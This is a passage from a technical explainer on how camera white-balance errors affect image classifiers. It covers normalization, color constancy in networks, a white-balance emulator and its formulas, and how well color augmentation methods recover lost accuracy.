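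(a − μ)/σ,

where μ is the feature's mean and σ its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. During training, the layer calculates μ and σ from the current batch of pictures. In use, it normally applies fixed values saved from training. If a cast raises a by d, the result rises by d/σ, and the error passes to the next layer. The ImageNet losses agree with this: ResNet-50, which has batch normalization, lost about as much accuracy as VGG-19, whose original design has none.

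Lengyel and colleagues observed such a shift in every layer they examined of a ResNet-18 when they darkened the test scenes, but they did not report the same measurement for colored light. One remedy is to recalculate μ and σ from the new pictures. This requires either a collection of pictures from the new conditions or large batches in which all classes appear about equally often, and a robot that processes one frame at a time has neither.

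Instance normalization calculates μ and σ separately for each picture. If a cast multiplied a feature by the same factor g everywhere, g would cancel out:

(ga − gμ)/(gσ) = (a − μ)/σ.

Instance normalization cannot fully remove a color cast from a finished picture, because photo-finishing makes the scaling of each color channel depend on brightness. It also removes color that belongs to the scene, much as the gray-world method does. Batch-instance normalization learns a mixture of batch and instance normalization, but Afifi and Brown note that its inventors did not study incorrect white balance.

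Vision transformers, the design behind many large vision models, typically use layer normalization, which rescales all the features of one small image patch together. This can reduce the effect of a change in brightness, but a color cast also changes the proportions between features, and rescaling them together does not undo that.

### Can a network learn to discount the light?

People see an object's color as fairly stable under different lights, an ability called color constancy. To find out whether networks can learn it, Flachot and colleagues rendered pictures of an object floating in a simple room with six colored patches on the back wall. They used 2,115 shapes and 1,600 surface colors from the Munsell system, a standard set of color chips, and the network had to name the chip that matched the object's color. One training set had a single daylight of about 6500 K. The other had 279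 natural lights, including 43 standard daylights from 4000 to 12,000 K and 236 lights measured in forests. The researchers trained ten copies of a small network on each set of 446,400 pictures.

The single-daylight networks were right on 86% of new pictures under the kinds of light used in training, and the varied-light networks were right on 76%. The researchers then tested both under four new lights, tinted yellow, blue, red and green. The varied-light networks had a median accuracy across the chips of 80%, compared with 0% for the single-daylight networks.

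To measure constancy, the researchers used the index

1 − e/s,

where e is the distance between the true color and the color the network chose, and s is the color shift caused by the light. A network that fully discounts the light scores 1, and one that ignores the change of light scores about 0. The varied-light networks had a median of 1. Correcting the pictures with the gray-world method gave 0.48, and even three gains calculated from the true color of the light gave only 0.65. The networks therefore learned something better than a single white-balance correction for the whole picture.

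The networks depended heavily on the surroundings to do it. Without the six patches, median accuracy fell from 80% to 40% and the index to 0.62. Accuracy fell to 0% when an object lit by one light was placed in a room lit by another, or when there was no background. ResNet-50 and two other large networks trained on the same task did not need the patches, but they also failed completely when the background was wrong or missing. A close-up of a single color, which makes auto white balance fail, would probably make these networks fail too.

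People rely on similar cues. *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026) compared how well volunteers in virtual reality and a network built on ResNet-50 could find the gray object under colored light. When the researchers recolored an indoor scene so that its average color worked against the color of the light, color constancy fell by 76 points for people and 87 for the network, on a scale where 100 is perfect. When they kept the color directly around the object constant under every light, it fell by 24 points for people and 17 for the network.

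A network can also learn to discount the color of the light without color labels. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Color Constancy*, Ernst, López and colleagues (2024) rendered 50 cubes that differed only in hue, each in 1,000 frames. Eight spotlights surrounded the cube, and in every frame each had a one-half chance of being on and took one of seven colors at random. They trained a small network to give similar outputs for successive frames of the same cube and different outputs for other frames. The cube's color stayed the same across successive frames while the lighting changed.

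A simple classifier then identified the cubes significantly better from the network's features than from raw pixels. The features also outperformed those of a network trained with color jitter. They still depended partly on the light, since another classifier could recover the spotlight settings from them with more than 50% accuracy, compared with 12.5% by guessing. The network may need this information to work out the cube's color. The task was easier than recognizing objects in photographs because every cube stood on the same neutral gray floor, which made the light easy to judge.

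### Large pretrained models

Large models have been trained on far more pictures than these networks, but researchers have mostly tested them on questions about color, not on recognizing objects under a cast. In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 155 models whether an object's color, size or shape stays the same when conditions change. Average accuracy was 58.8% for color and 72.3% for shape. Models with ten times as many parameters tended to score about ten points higher on color, but parameter count explained only about 10% of the variation between models. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now well out of date.

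*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the features of image-processing networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, could recover an object's usual color from a picture that was grayscale or showed the object in the wrong color. The networks therefore hold information about typical color that does not depend on the color they receive, which may help them recognize objects under a cast. However, recoloring an object is a different test from changing the light on a whole scene.

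*When Lighting Deceives* (2025) notes a lack of tests of vision-language models under natural changes in lighting. The robot study by Watanabe and colleagues fills part of this gap, and its results suggest that large-scale pretraining is not enough to make a model robust to such changes. SmolVLA and OpenVLA, a robot model with seven billion parameters, both build on pretrained vision-language models. Under the most damaging spotlight the researchers found, OpenVLA's success rate on one set of simulated tasks fell from 84.0% to 1.6%.

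### Familiar and unfamiliar lights

Flachot and colleagues' networks discounted some lights better than others. The four test lights were equally far from neutral, but the average constancy index was 0.96 under yellow light and 0.82 under red. Yellow and blue lie along the daylight locus, the curve of natural daylight colors, while red and green lie at right angles to it. The researchers think the networks did better under yellow because the natural lights used in training varied mostly between yellow and blue.

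The explanation is plausible, but testing it directly would require training networks on lights that vary mostly between red and green. Ernst and colleagues used strongly red and green spotlights but did not compare constancy across light colors. The stable accuracy that Zini and colleagues measured was only for black-body lights.

The same difference could matter for white balance. A network trained only on varied color temperatures may cope better with an orange cast than with an equally strong green one. The index of 0.82 under red light suggests that some of this ability would carry over to other casts, at least for shifts as small as those in the test.

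## How can a white-balance error be added to a finished photograph?

Reprocessing the raw image with the wrong white-balance setting adds the error exactly. Most training collections contain only finished pictures, so developers have to imitate the error by changing the colors. The white-balance emulator that Afifi and Brown used for their ImageNet tests copies color changes from photographs that exist in both well-balanced and badly balanced versions. The other common methods apply a simple formula to the pixel values. They are faster and easier to control, but their results look less like real camera errors.

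### Building the emulator

Afifi and Brown started from pictures that Afifi and colleagues had rendered from raw files to study how to remove color casts. The raw files come from seven Canon, Nikon and Fujifilm cameras. For every scene, the researchers made a reference picture with its white balance set from a gray patch on a color chart.

The emulator uses 1,797 of these reference pictures, each paired with ten other renderings, for a total of 17,970 pairs. The ten renderings combine five color temperatures with two photo-finishing styles, Adobe Standard and Camera Standard. The color temperatures are 2850, 3800, 5500, 6500 and 7500 K, which match the usual menu settings for incandescent light, fluorescent light, daylight, clouds and shade.

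For every pair, Afifi and Brown fitted a formula that turns the colors of the reference picture into those of the wrong rendering. The formula first expands the three values of a pixel into nine terms:

φ(R, G, B) = (R, G, B, RG, RB, GB, R², G², B²).

Each channel of the recolored pixel is a weighted sum of these terms. Three channels with nine weights each make a 3×9 matrix, M. The fit finds the M that minimizes

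‖M · φ(I_ref) − I_t‖,

where I_ref holds the pixels of the reference picture, I_t holds the same pixels rendered at color temperature t, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared differences. This is ordinary least squares, the method that fits a straight line to scattered points, and it has a direct solution:

M = I_t Φᵀ (Φ Φᵀ)⁻¹,

where Φ is the table of terms, with nine rows and one column per pixel.

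The formula includes squares and products because a tone curve makes a wrong gain affect dark and bright pixels differently. For example, 1.5B − 0.6B² equals B times (1.5 − 0.6B), so it multiplies dark blues by a larger factor than bright ones. The formula can also add some of one channel to another, which helps it approximate the camera's color matrices. It has no constant term, so black stays black.

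The nine terms may not be the best choice. *Supplemental Material for When Color Constancy Goes Wrong* (Afifi, Price and colleagues, 2019) compared eight sets of terms for the reverse task of removing a cast, from the three channel values alone to 34 terms. The most accurate set had 11 terms, the nine above plus the product RGB and a constant. Afifi and Brown do not report a similar comparison for adding a cast.

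### Applying it to a new picture

A new photograph has no wrong rendering to fit a matrix to, so the emulator combines matrices from reference pictures with similar colors. It ignores what the pictures show and compares only their color histograms, which record how much of each color a picture contains. For each pixel it calculates

u = log R − log G and v = log R − log B,

which describe the pixel's color regardless of its brightness. It sorts the pixels into a square grid of u and v values, where bright pixels count for more than dark ones. It then does the same with green and with blue in place of red, which gives three grids. The cast-removal method on which the emulator builds uses grids of 60 by 60 cells, or 10,800 numbers per picture. Principal component analysis, a standard technique for summarizing many related numbers with a few, reduces the histogram to 55 numbers.

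The emulator then finds the 25 reference pictures whose 55 numbers are closest to those of the new picture. If the distances are d₁ to d₂₅, reference picture j receives the weight

α_j = exp(−d_j² / 2σ²) / Σ_k exp(−d_k² / 2σ²), with σ = 0.25.

The weights add up to one, and they shrink quickly with distance. With only three reference pictures at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the weights would be 0.43, 0.34 and 0.23. The final matrix for a setting t is the weighted average of the 25 matrices for that setting, and it recolors every pixel of the new picture:

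M_t = Σ_j α_j M_t^(j), Î_t = M_t · φ(I_new).

The matrices for all ten settings come from the same 25 reference pictures. On Afifi and Brown's computer, producing ten versions of a 12-megapixel picture took 7.3 seconds, or one second with a graphics processor.

The next table gives a matrix for a bluish cast. Its weights are invented to keep the arithmetic short. A fitted matrix would normally have 27 nonzero weights.

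| New value | R | G | B | RG | RB | GB | R² | G² | B² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |

An orange pixel at (0.80, 0.50, 0.20) has the nine terms 0.80, 0.50, 0.20, 0.40, 0.16, 0.10, 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04. Its new values are

red = 0.55 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.64 = 0.638,

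green = 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.515,

blue = 0.10 × 0.50 + 1.50 × 0.20 − 0.60 × 0.04 = 0.326.

The orange becomes a dull brown. The same matrix turns a middle gray at (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) into a clear blue at (0.39, 0.50, 0.65), but it moves white only to (0.90, 1.00, 1.00).

Developers can create the altered pictures in advance or during training. The Afifi and Brown code includes a demonstration that applies a random setting to a photograph of a hamster each time the program loads it. In ten tries, VGG-19 labeled the picture "hamster" twice, "toy poodle" three times and "hen" five times.

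### How close the result is to a real camera's

The usual measure of the difference between two colors is ΔE (delta E). It uses the CIE L\*a\*b\* color space, in which L\* is lightness from 0 to 100, a\* runs from green to red and b\* runs from blue to yellow. The space is arranged so that equal distances look roughly equally different to people. The oldest version, ΔE 76, is the straight-line distance:

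ΔE = √((ΔL\*)² + (Δa\*)² + (Δb\*)²).

A gray at (50, 0, 0) and a slightly bluish gray at (50, 0, −4) are therefore 4 apart. ΔE 2000, the version used in the tests below, adjusts this distance because people notice some color differences more easily than others. As a rule of thumb, a ΔE of about 1 is the smallest difference people can see side by side. A picture's error is the average ΔE over its pixels.

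Afifi and Brown published one worked comparison, using a photograph with a correct color temperature of 5600 K. They rendered its raw file at 2850 and 7500 K in both styles, then had the emulator produce the same four versions from the finished picture. The emulated pictures differed from the real ones by 3.2 to 4.7 ΔE, which is visible side by side but much smaller than a strong cast. For example, the invented matrix shifts middle gray by about 24 ΔE, using the simple ΔE 76 formula.

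That example was better than average. In *Deep White-Balance Editing*, Afifi and Brown (2020) tested the emulator on 40,222 pictures rendered from two collections of raw photographs and compared it with a neural network they had trained for the same task.

| Source of the pictures | Number of pictures | Emulator, average ΔE | Emulator, middle half of pictures | Neural network, average ΔE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
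| Cube+ | 10,242 | 7.86 | 4.00 to 10.46 | 5.98 |
| MIT-Adobe FiveK | 29,980 | 6.83 | 3.80 to 8.89 | 5.24 |

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the emulator. Its matrices suit only well-balanced pictures, and some of the input pictures probably had a color cast already, because the raw photographs were rendered with various white-balance settings. Even so, an average error of about 7 is large enough that emulated pictures only approximate a camera's real mistakes.

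The emulator probably still comes closer than three gains per picture would. The available comparison is the cast-removal test from the first section. Afifi reports that three gains calculated from a known gray patch left a ΔE error of 4.69 on the main set, compared with 3.58 for the polynomial method. On the pictures from other cameras, the errors were 8.53 and 5.60, respectively.

When emulated casts are used to test or train a classifier, the network should also react to them as it does to real ones. In one published example, AlexNet recognized a fox squirrel in the well-balanced picture. It labeled real renderings at 2850, 3800 and 7500 K "lynx", "lynx" and "Egyptian cat", and it gave the corresponding emulated pictures the same labels. This is encouraging, but a single picture is weak evidence of how often the labels agree.

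### What the emulator cannot reproduce

The emulator works properly only if the input picture is well balanced. If a picture is already too blue, the matrix for 2850 K makes it even bluer, perhaps bluer than any camera setting would, and the matrix for 7500 K may partly correct the color cast. This matters little for web photographs, which rarely have strong casts, but it matters more for unselected frames from a live camera.

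The emulator also has little information about the scene's original light. A camera set to 2850 K turns a daylight scene strongly blue but leaves a scene under a household bulb nearly neutral. The two scenes may have similar colors when well balanced, so the 25 closest reference pictures can include both kinds. The averaged matrix then gives a moderate cast that is wrong for both. This may explain part of the measured error, although nobody seems to have tested it.

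The emulator has five fixed color temperatures and cannot add a chosen amount of green or magenta tint. For a scene lit at 5000 K, the 2850 K setting produces an error of about 151 reciprocal units towards blue, while the 7500 K setting produces an error of only 67 towards orange. Emulated training pictures of such scenes therefore have stronger blue casts than orange ones.

The neural network in *Deep White-Balance Editing* can produce the settings in between. It creates one version of the picture at 2850 K and one at 7500 K, then mixes them. For a target color temperature t, the share of the 2850 K version is

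b = (1/t − 1/7500) / (1/2850 − 1/7500).

At 5500 K this gives b = 0.22, so the result is 22% the 2850 K version and 78% the other version. The same mixing could be applied to the emulator's output. This would help in searching for the most damaging color temperature, but it would not add tint.

The emulator varies photo-finishing even less than color temperature. It offers two styles, although Afifi and colleagues could render some raw files in more than 25 combinations of style and white balance. Its final matrix is an average over several cameras, so it does not represent any particular model. None of the seven cameras is a phone. In the cast-removal tests, using a single camera's Standard style gave errors of 6.72 to 10.01 ΔE on pictures from other cameras, while using all seven cameras and all their styles gave 5.60. A wider choice of cameras and styles might also improve the emulator.

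The emulator recolors the whole picture with one matrix, so pixels with the same color always change in the same way. In mixed light, a camera may leave one side of a room orange and the other neutral, but the emulator cannot add a cast to one side only. It also cannot imitate the local tone adjustments that many phones make. The neural network has the same limitation because it recolors a copy whose longer side is at most 656 pixels, fits a single 11-term formula to the change, and applies that formula to the full-size picture.

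The emulator may also work less well on very small pictures. A CIFAR picture has 1,024 pixels, while the reference pictures have several hundred thousand on average. If the emulator uses the 60-by-60 grids of the cast-removal method, most cells of a CIFAR histogram are empty, which may make the search for similar pictures less reliable. This could be one reason emulated errors reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 so much more than errors rendered from raw files.

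According to the related work section of *Perception-Inspired Color Space Design for Photo White Balance Editing* (2025), research on recoloring finished photographs has largely moved from looking up examples to using neural networks. Most of the methods it describes remove color casts, and a network that removes a cast can't necessarily add one, so the 2019 emulator remains useful for augmentation.

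### Shifts, hue changes and gains

The simplest alternative adds a random number to each channel:

R′ = R + x_R, G′ = G + x_G, B′ = B + x_B.

For comparison with their emulator, Afifi and Brown tried several ranges of shifts and kept the one that worked best, a normal distribution with a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The paper does not specify the scale of pixel values, but if they run from 0 to 1, these shifts are very large. Even a small shift tints black areas, which a white-balance error leaves black.

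Hue-saturation-value (HSV) jitter first describes each pixel by its hue, the angle on the color wheel, its saturation, the strength of the color, and its value, the largest of the three channel values. It then changes these numbers at random:

H′ = H + x, S′ = s₁ · S, V′ = s₂ · V.

Afifi and Brown drew the hue shift from the same distribution as the channel shifts. They drew the two factors from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.6. A hue shift can turn skin green or grass purple, but unlike a white-balance error, it never tints a gray wall. Standard color jitter changes hue and saturation in much the same way.

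A developer can also apply diagonal gains, as a camera does to raw values:

R′ = g_R · R, G′ = g_G · G, B′ = g_B · B.

On a finished photograph, the result is wrong at most brightness levels. The table shows each method applied to four colors. The shifts and gains give middle gray the same cast as the invented emulator matrix, and the program clips values below 0 or above 1.

| Method | Black | Middle gray (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | White | Orange (0.80, 0.50, 0.20) |
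|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented emulator matrix | 0, 0, 0 | 0.39, 0.50, 0.65 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.64, 0.52, 0.33 |
| Gains of 0.775, 1 and 1.3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.39, 0.50, 0.65 | 0.78, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.62, 0.50, 0.26 |
| Shifts of −0.11, 0 and 0.15 | 0, 0, 0.15 | 0.39, 0.50, 0.65 | 0.89, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.69, 0.50, 0.35 |
| Hue turned by 90 degrees | 0, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.20, 0.80, 0.20 |

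An augmentation can be useful even if its colors are unrealistic. *Improving the color accuracy of lighting estimation models* recolors training pictures to suit a wide range of lights, including some that real cameras' white balance may never produce. The recoloring is meant solely to give the network more variety. A color cast that looks realistic will not necessarily train a better classifier.

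### Planckian Jitter

Zini and colleagues call their way of tinting pictures with black-body colors Planckian Jitter. The program picks a temperature T between 3000 and 15,000 K and calculates how much light a black body emits at each wavelength λ, using Planck's law:

σ_T(λ) = 2πhc² / (λ⁵ (e^(hc/(kTλ)) − 1)).

Here h is Planck's constant, c the speed of light and k Boltzmann's constant. The program evaluates this every 10 nanometers from 400 to 700, roughly the range of visible light. It converts the result to CIE XYZ and then to L\*a\*b\*, where it sets the lightness of every light to 50 so that only the color differs. Finally, it converts the light to sRGB, which gives three numbers (ρ_R, ρ_G, ρ_B), and multiplies the picture by them:

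R′ = ρ_R · R, G′ = ρ_G · G, B′ = ρ_B · B.

At 3000 K, these steps give about (0.67, 0.40, 0.00). Relative to green, this raises red by about two thirds and removes almost all the blue, so the picture turns deep orange. At 15,000 K, the steps give about (0.35, 0.46, 0.70), which lowers red by about 24% and raises blue by about 50% relative to green. The temperature here is that of the light on the scene, so a low value gives an orange picture, whereas a low camera setting in the emulator gives a blue one.

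The last step changes brightness and contrast:

I″ = c_B · c_C · I′ + (1 − c_C) · mean(c_B · I′).

With both coefficients at 0.8, the picture becomes 20% darker, and every pixel moves a fifth of the way towards the average.

Sampling a temperature gives many more options than five fixed settings. But the gains still act on finished pixel values, and the method treats the original light as white and cannot adjust green or magenta tint. Zini and colleagues also note that it leaves out shadows, secondary lights and light reflected between objects.

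The range is uneven in the opposite direction from the emulator's. Relative to 6500 K, the 3000 K limit is about 180 reciprocal units towards orange, while the 15,000 K limit is only 87 towards blue. If a developer spaces the temperatures evenly in kelvin, about 70% of them lie on the blue side, so training includes many blue tints and fewer orange ones, some of which are much stronger than any of the blue ones.

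*Generative Photographic Control for Scene-Consistent Video Cinematic Editing* (2025) describes similar recoloring outside classification. Its training videos are recolored with a formula that converts color temperature in kelvin to red, green and blue values. The temperatures run from 2000 to 10,000 K, with 6500 K as the starting point.

### Rendering again from the raw file

With a raw file, a developer can introduce the error at the same stage as a camera would. Following the equation I_sRGB = f(T · D · I_raw) from the first section, the developer replaces the gains in D with those for the wrong light, chooses the color matrix T for that light, and applies the photo-finishing f to the result. The change to T is easy to miss. *Edit-aware RAW Reconstruction* (2025) describes a training method that blends two factory matrices into a new one for every light it samples. The software in *Modular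 Neural Image Signal Processing* (2025), which lets the user set both color temperature and tint, also recalculates the matrix when the white balance changes.

Researchers still have to judge which wrong settings to use. *Edit-aware RAW Reconstruction* samples light close to the camera's own estimate, because people usually make only small adjustments when they edit a photograph. That range suits photo editing but would leave out the large errors a robot might encounter.

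Re-rendering also depends on how well the software imitates the camera's photo-finishing. *Time-Aware Auto White Balance in Mobile Photography* (2025) introduced a dataset of raw phone photographs with versions finished by an expert, including local tone adjustments, and versions in five other picture styles. A developer could use such pairs to train software to imitate more varied photo-finishing, then give that software raw images with the wrong white-balance gains.

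For networks that take raw images as input, a developer can apply the gains directly to the training data without imitating photo-finishing. The augmentation in *RAW-Adapter* (2025) multiplies the three channels by random numbers that add up to 3, such as 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. This can produce a color cast in any direction, including green and magenta, but the numbers are not based on the colors of real lights.

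*RAWild* (2026) describes a more detailed simulation for object detection. The simulation samples black-body lights from 2500 to 20,000 K and adds tint separately, with green fixed and red changing half as much as blue. It also converts colors from one camera's sensor to another's and adds small errors to the sensor's readings. It covers a wider range of lights than either the emulator or Planckian Jitter, and it includes differences between sensors that changing the white balance alone cannot reproduce.

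## Does training on emulated errors work, and is correcting the image a better remedy?

Training on emulated white-balance errors works, at least for the small networks that researchers have tried it on. In Afifi and Brown's test with pictures rendered from raw files, it recovered almost all the accuracy lost to wrong settings. Correcting the pictures before classifying them did nearly as well, and so did ordinary color jitter, which is not designed to imitate a camera. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a large modern network.

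### Three strategies and five training sets

Afifi and Brown compared three ways to protect a network from color casts:

- correct each picture just before the network classifies it, which assumes that the training pictures already have good white balance;
- correct the training pictures too, in case some of them have a cast;
- correct nothing, and add copies with emulated casts to the training set.

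They corrected the images with the polynomial recoloring method described in the first section. They expect it to leave a well-balanced picture almost unchanged, because one of the five color temperatures in its reference data usually looks close to the correct one. They also tried gray-world correction with three gains and found it inadequate on finished pictures. In their example, AlexNet misclassified several dog pictures with a color cast and still misclassified them after gray-world correction.

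Each network was trained on five sets of pictures. One contained the originals and another the corrected pictures. The other three each contained the originals plus ten altered copies of every picture, with one set using HSV jitter, one using RGB jitter (a random shift of each channel) and one using the emulator.

### Gains and costs on emulated casts

The next table gives accuracy on ordinary test pictures and on the same pictures with emulated color casts. None of the test pictures were corrected, so the row for corrected training pictures shows only the effect of changing the training set.

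| Training pictures | SmallNet, CIFAR-10: ordinary | SmallNet, CIFAR-10: casts | AlexNet, CIFAR-10: ordinary | AlexNet, CIFAR-10: casts | AlexNet, CIFAR-100: ordinary | AlexNet, CIFAR-100: casts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.799 | 0.655 | 0.933 | 0.797 | 0.768 | 0.526 |
| Corrected | 0.801 | 0.683 | 0.932 | 0.811 | 0.757 | 0.543 |
| Plus HSV jitter | 0.801 | 0.747 | 0.923 | 0.864 | 0.722 | 0.613 |
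| Plus RGB jitter | 0.780 | 0.765 | 0.922 | 0.872 | 0.723 | 0.645 |
| Plus emulated casts | 0.809 | 0.786 | 0.926 | 0.889 | 0.735 | 0.670 |

On CIFAR-100, emulator training raised AlexNet's accuracy under casts by 14.4 points, recovering about 60% of the accuracy lost to them, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures by 3.3 points. Whether it raises accuracy overall depends on how often casts occur. If 100 of every 1,000 pictures have a cast like those in the test, the network gains about 14 correct answers on them and loses about 30 on the other 900. The two effects balance when about 19% of the pictures have a cast. On CIFAR-10, where emulator training lowered AlexNet's accuracy on ordinary pictures by only 0.7 points, they balance at about 7%. Real casts are probably milder than those in the test, so they would reduce accuracy less and the break-even share would be higher.

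The training schedule may explain part of the accuracy lost on ordinary pictures. To keep the comparison fair, Afifi and Brown gave every network the same number of weight updates, about 29,000 for classification. A network without augmentation went through its training set 300 times, while one with augmentation went through its tenfold larger set only 30 times. They acknowledge that the augmented networks did not get the full benefit of the extra pictures. Longer training might therefore reduce the loss on ordinary pictures and increase the gain under color casts, with both jitter and the emulator.

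They did not test these remedies on ImageNet, because making ten copies of each picture would have produced a training set of about ten million images. They therefore did not measure how much of the ten-point ImageNet loss described earlier a remedy could recover. Altering pictures at random during training, as the emulator's demonstration code does, would avoid the larger training set.

The emulator had its clearest advantage over jitter in semantic segmentation. SegNet's pixel accuracy on ADE20K pictures with color casts was 0.557 after ordinary training. It rose to 0.581 with emulator training but fell to 0.536 with HSV jitter and 0.534 with RGB jitter. RGB jitter also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 5.9 points. Color may matter more when a network has to label sky, grass and water pixel by pixel, in which case jitter that turns grass purple would remove a useful clue. Training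 on corrected pictures did nearly as well as the emulator under color casts, at 0.579, and did not lower accuracy on ordinary pictures.

### Emulator or plain jitter?

The emulator produced both the training copies and the test pictures in the table above, so a network could learn quirks of the emulator along with the effects of white balance. Afifi and Brown call this arrangement less than optimal but trust that the emulator is realistic enough. The segmentation tests in their supplement give a reason for caution, because each augmentation did best on pictures altered in the same way. Networks trained on RGB or HSV jitter did better than the emulator-trained network on pictures with that kind of jitter.

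A stricter design leaves out of training any augmentation that overlaps the test. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) trained a classifier to separate normal pictures from pictures with something wrong in them, and tested it on zoomed-out and brightened pictures. It trained one version this way and another with the full set of augmentations. The full version did better on unaltered pictures, but the paper based its claims about robustness on the other one.

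In the CIFAR-100 test, the RGB jitter results are better evidence that color augmentation helps, because random shifts don't use the same formula as the emulator that made the test images. Jitter raised AlexNet's accuracy under color casts by 11.9 points, more than four fifths of the gain from training with the emulator. Most of the improvement therefore does not depend on using the same tool for training and testing.

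The pictures rendered from raw files are a fairer test because the emulator had no part in making them. They are not entirely independent of it, though, since the emulator's reference pictures also come in an Adobe rendering style.

| Training pictures | SmallNet, good white balance | SmallNet, varied settings | AlexNet, good white balance | AlexNet, varied settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.467 | 0.404 | 0.792 | 0.734 |
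| Plus HSV jitter | 0.477 | 0.462 | 0.790 | 0.771 |
| Plus RGB jitter | 0.474 | 0.475 | 0.791 | 0.779 |
| Plus emulated casts | 0.494 | 0.496 | 0.799 | 0.788 |

Training on emulated errors recovered 5.4 of the 5.8 points of accuracy AlexNet had lost, and slightly raised its accuracy on well-balanced pictures. The network was trained on CIFAR-10's tiny pictures but tested on photographs from other collections, so the added variety may have helped with more than color.

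Emulator training had only a small lead over RGB jitter on the varied settings, 0.9 points for AlexNet and 2.1 for SmallNet. The lead was almost the same on well-balanced pictures, which have no cast, at 0.8 and 2.0 points. AlexNet's accuracy dropped by 1.1 points from good to varied settings after emulator training and by 1.2 points after RGB jitter. SmallNet's accuracy did not drop in either case. RGB jitter therefore made both networks about as insensitive to white balance as the emulator did. Emulator training gave slightly higher accuracy on all pictures, perhaps because the emulator's copies look more like photographs.

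Even that advantage is uncertain. The test contains 518 photographs, so 0.9 points is about five of them and 2.1 points is about eleven. Accuracy can easily differ by a point between repeated training runs, and Afifi and Brown don't report this variation. AlexNet's gain of 5.4 points over training without augmentation is about 28 photographs and is much less likely to be due to chance.

SmallNet and AlexNet also represent current networks poorly. SmallNet classified fewer than half of the raw photographs correctly under every strategy, and AlexNet dates from 2012. Larger networks generally depend less on color, as De and Pedersen's channel tests suggest, so they have less accuracy to recover. They might also lose less accuracy on ordinary pictures.

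### Black-body tints for networks that learn without labels

Planckian Jitter, which multiplies an image's color channels by the color of a black-body light, has had mixed results. Zini and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet without labels using standard color jitter, and another using Planckian Jitter. For each of five tasks, they then trained a simple classifier on each network's features, on the two networks' features joined together, and, for comparison, on the joined features of two networks both trained with standard jitter. The table gives accuracy in percent.

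| Task | Standard jitter | Planckian Jitter | Both joined | Two standard networks joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200) | 54.5 | 56.3 | 60.7 | 56.2 |
| Fruit and vegetables (VegFru) | 67.6 | 65.8 | 74.7 | 70.6 |
| Textures (T1K+) | 71.4 | 77.4 | 80.5 | 73.5 |
| Social events (USED) | 59.9 | 60.0 | 64.1 | 61.1 |
| Flowers (Flowers-102) | 93.2 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 93.1 |

Planckian Jitter clearly beat standard jitter on textures, beat it slightly on birds, matched it on social events, and trailed it on the other two tasks. It did worst on CIFAR-100, where a smaller network trained on 32-pixel images reached 47.3% accuracy, compared with 59.9% for standard jitter. It also trailed by 4 to 9 points with three other methods of learning without labels.

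Standard jitter's lead over Planckian Jitter on CIFAR-100 came mostly from one step, which turns some copies gray. Without that step, standard jitter's accuracy fell to 42.0%, below Planckian Jitter's. A network that has to match a gray copy with a colored one cannot rely on color, so it has to learn shape and texture. Planckian Jitter's black-body tints leave color differences within a picture largely intact, so the network can often match copies by color alone.

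The parts of Planckian Jitter also contribute unequally. On the 32-pixel flower pictures, accuracy was 36.5% without color augmentation, 39.5% with random tints alone, and 42.0% with brightness and contrast changes alone. The full method reached 42.8%, so adding tints to the brightness and contrast changes raised accuracy by less than a percentage point.

Joining the two networks' features gave the best result on every task, beating two joined standard networks by 0.9 to 7 points. The features are therefore complementary, but using both requires training and running two networks.

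None of these tasks includes color casts, so they measure ordinary accuracy, unlike the test under black-body lights described earlier. When Zini and colleagues turned flower pictures gray, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 89.5% for the network trained with standard jitter and from 89.0% to 21.4% for the one trained with Planckian Jitter. A network that depends so heavily on color may do badly under a green or magenta cast, which its training never included.

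### Color augmentation in medical classifiers

Recent tests of color augmentation on classifiers come mainly from medicine, where pictures from different hospitals differ in color because of scanners, cameras and tissue stains. Like white-balance errors, these differences change the overall color of a picture, though the two are not the same.

Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Simple, Safe, and Overlooked*, recolor each training picture to match the color statistics of another one picked at random from the training set. For each channel they calculate

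x′ = (x − μ_c) · σ_s/σ_c + μ_s,

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the picture being changed, and μ_s and σ_s are those of the other picture. If a red channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the other picture has 0.6 and 0.1, a red value of 0.9 becomes 0.8. The method amounts to a gain and a shift for each channel, with sizes that come from real pictures instead of a random distribution.

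They trained DenseNet-121 with this augmentation and with 16 alternatives, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. They then averaged eight scores, one for twelve standard medical datasets combined and one for each of seven tests with a shift between training and test pictures. The mean was 0.45 without augmentation, 0.55 with color jitter and 0.58 with color matching.

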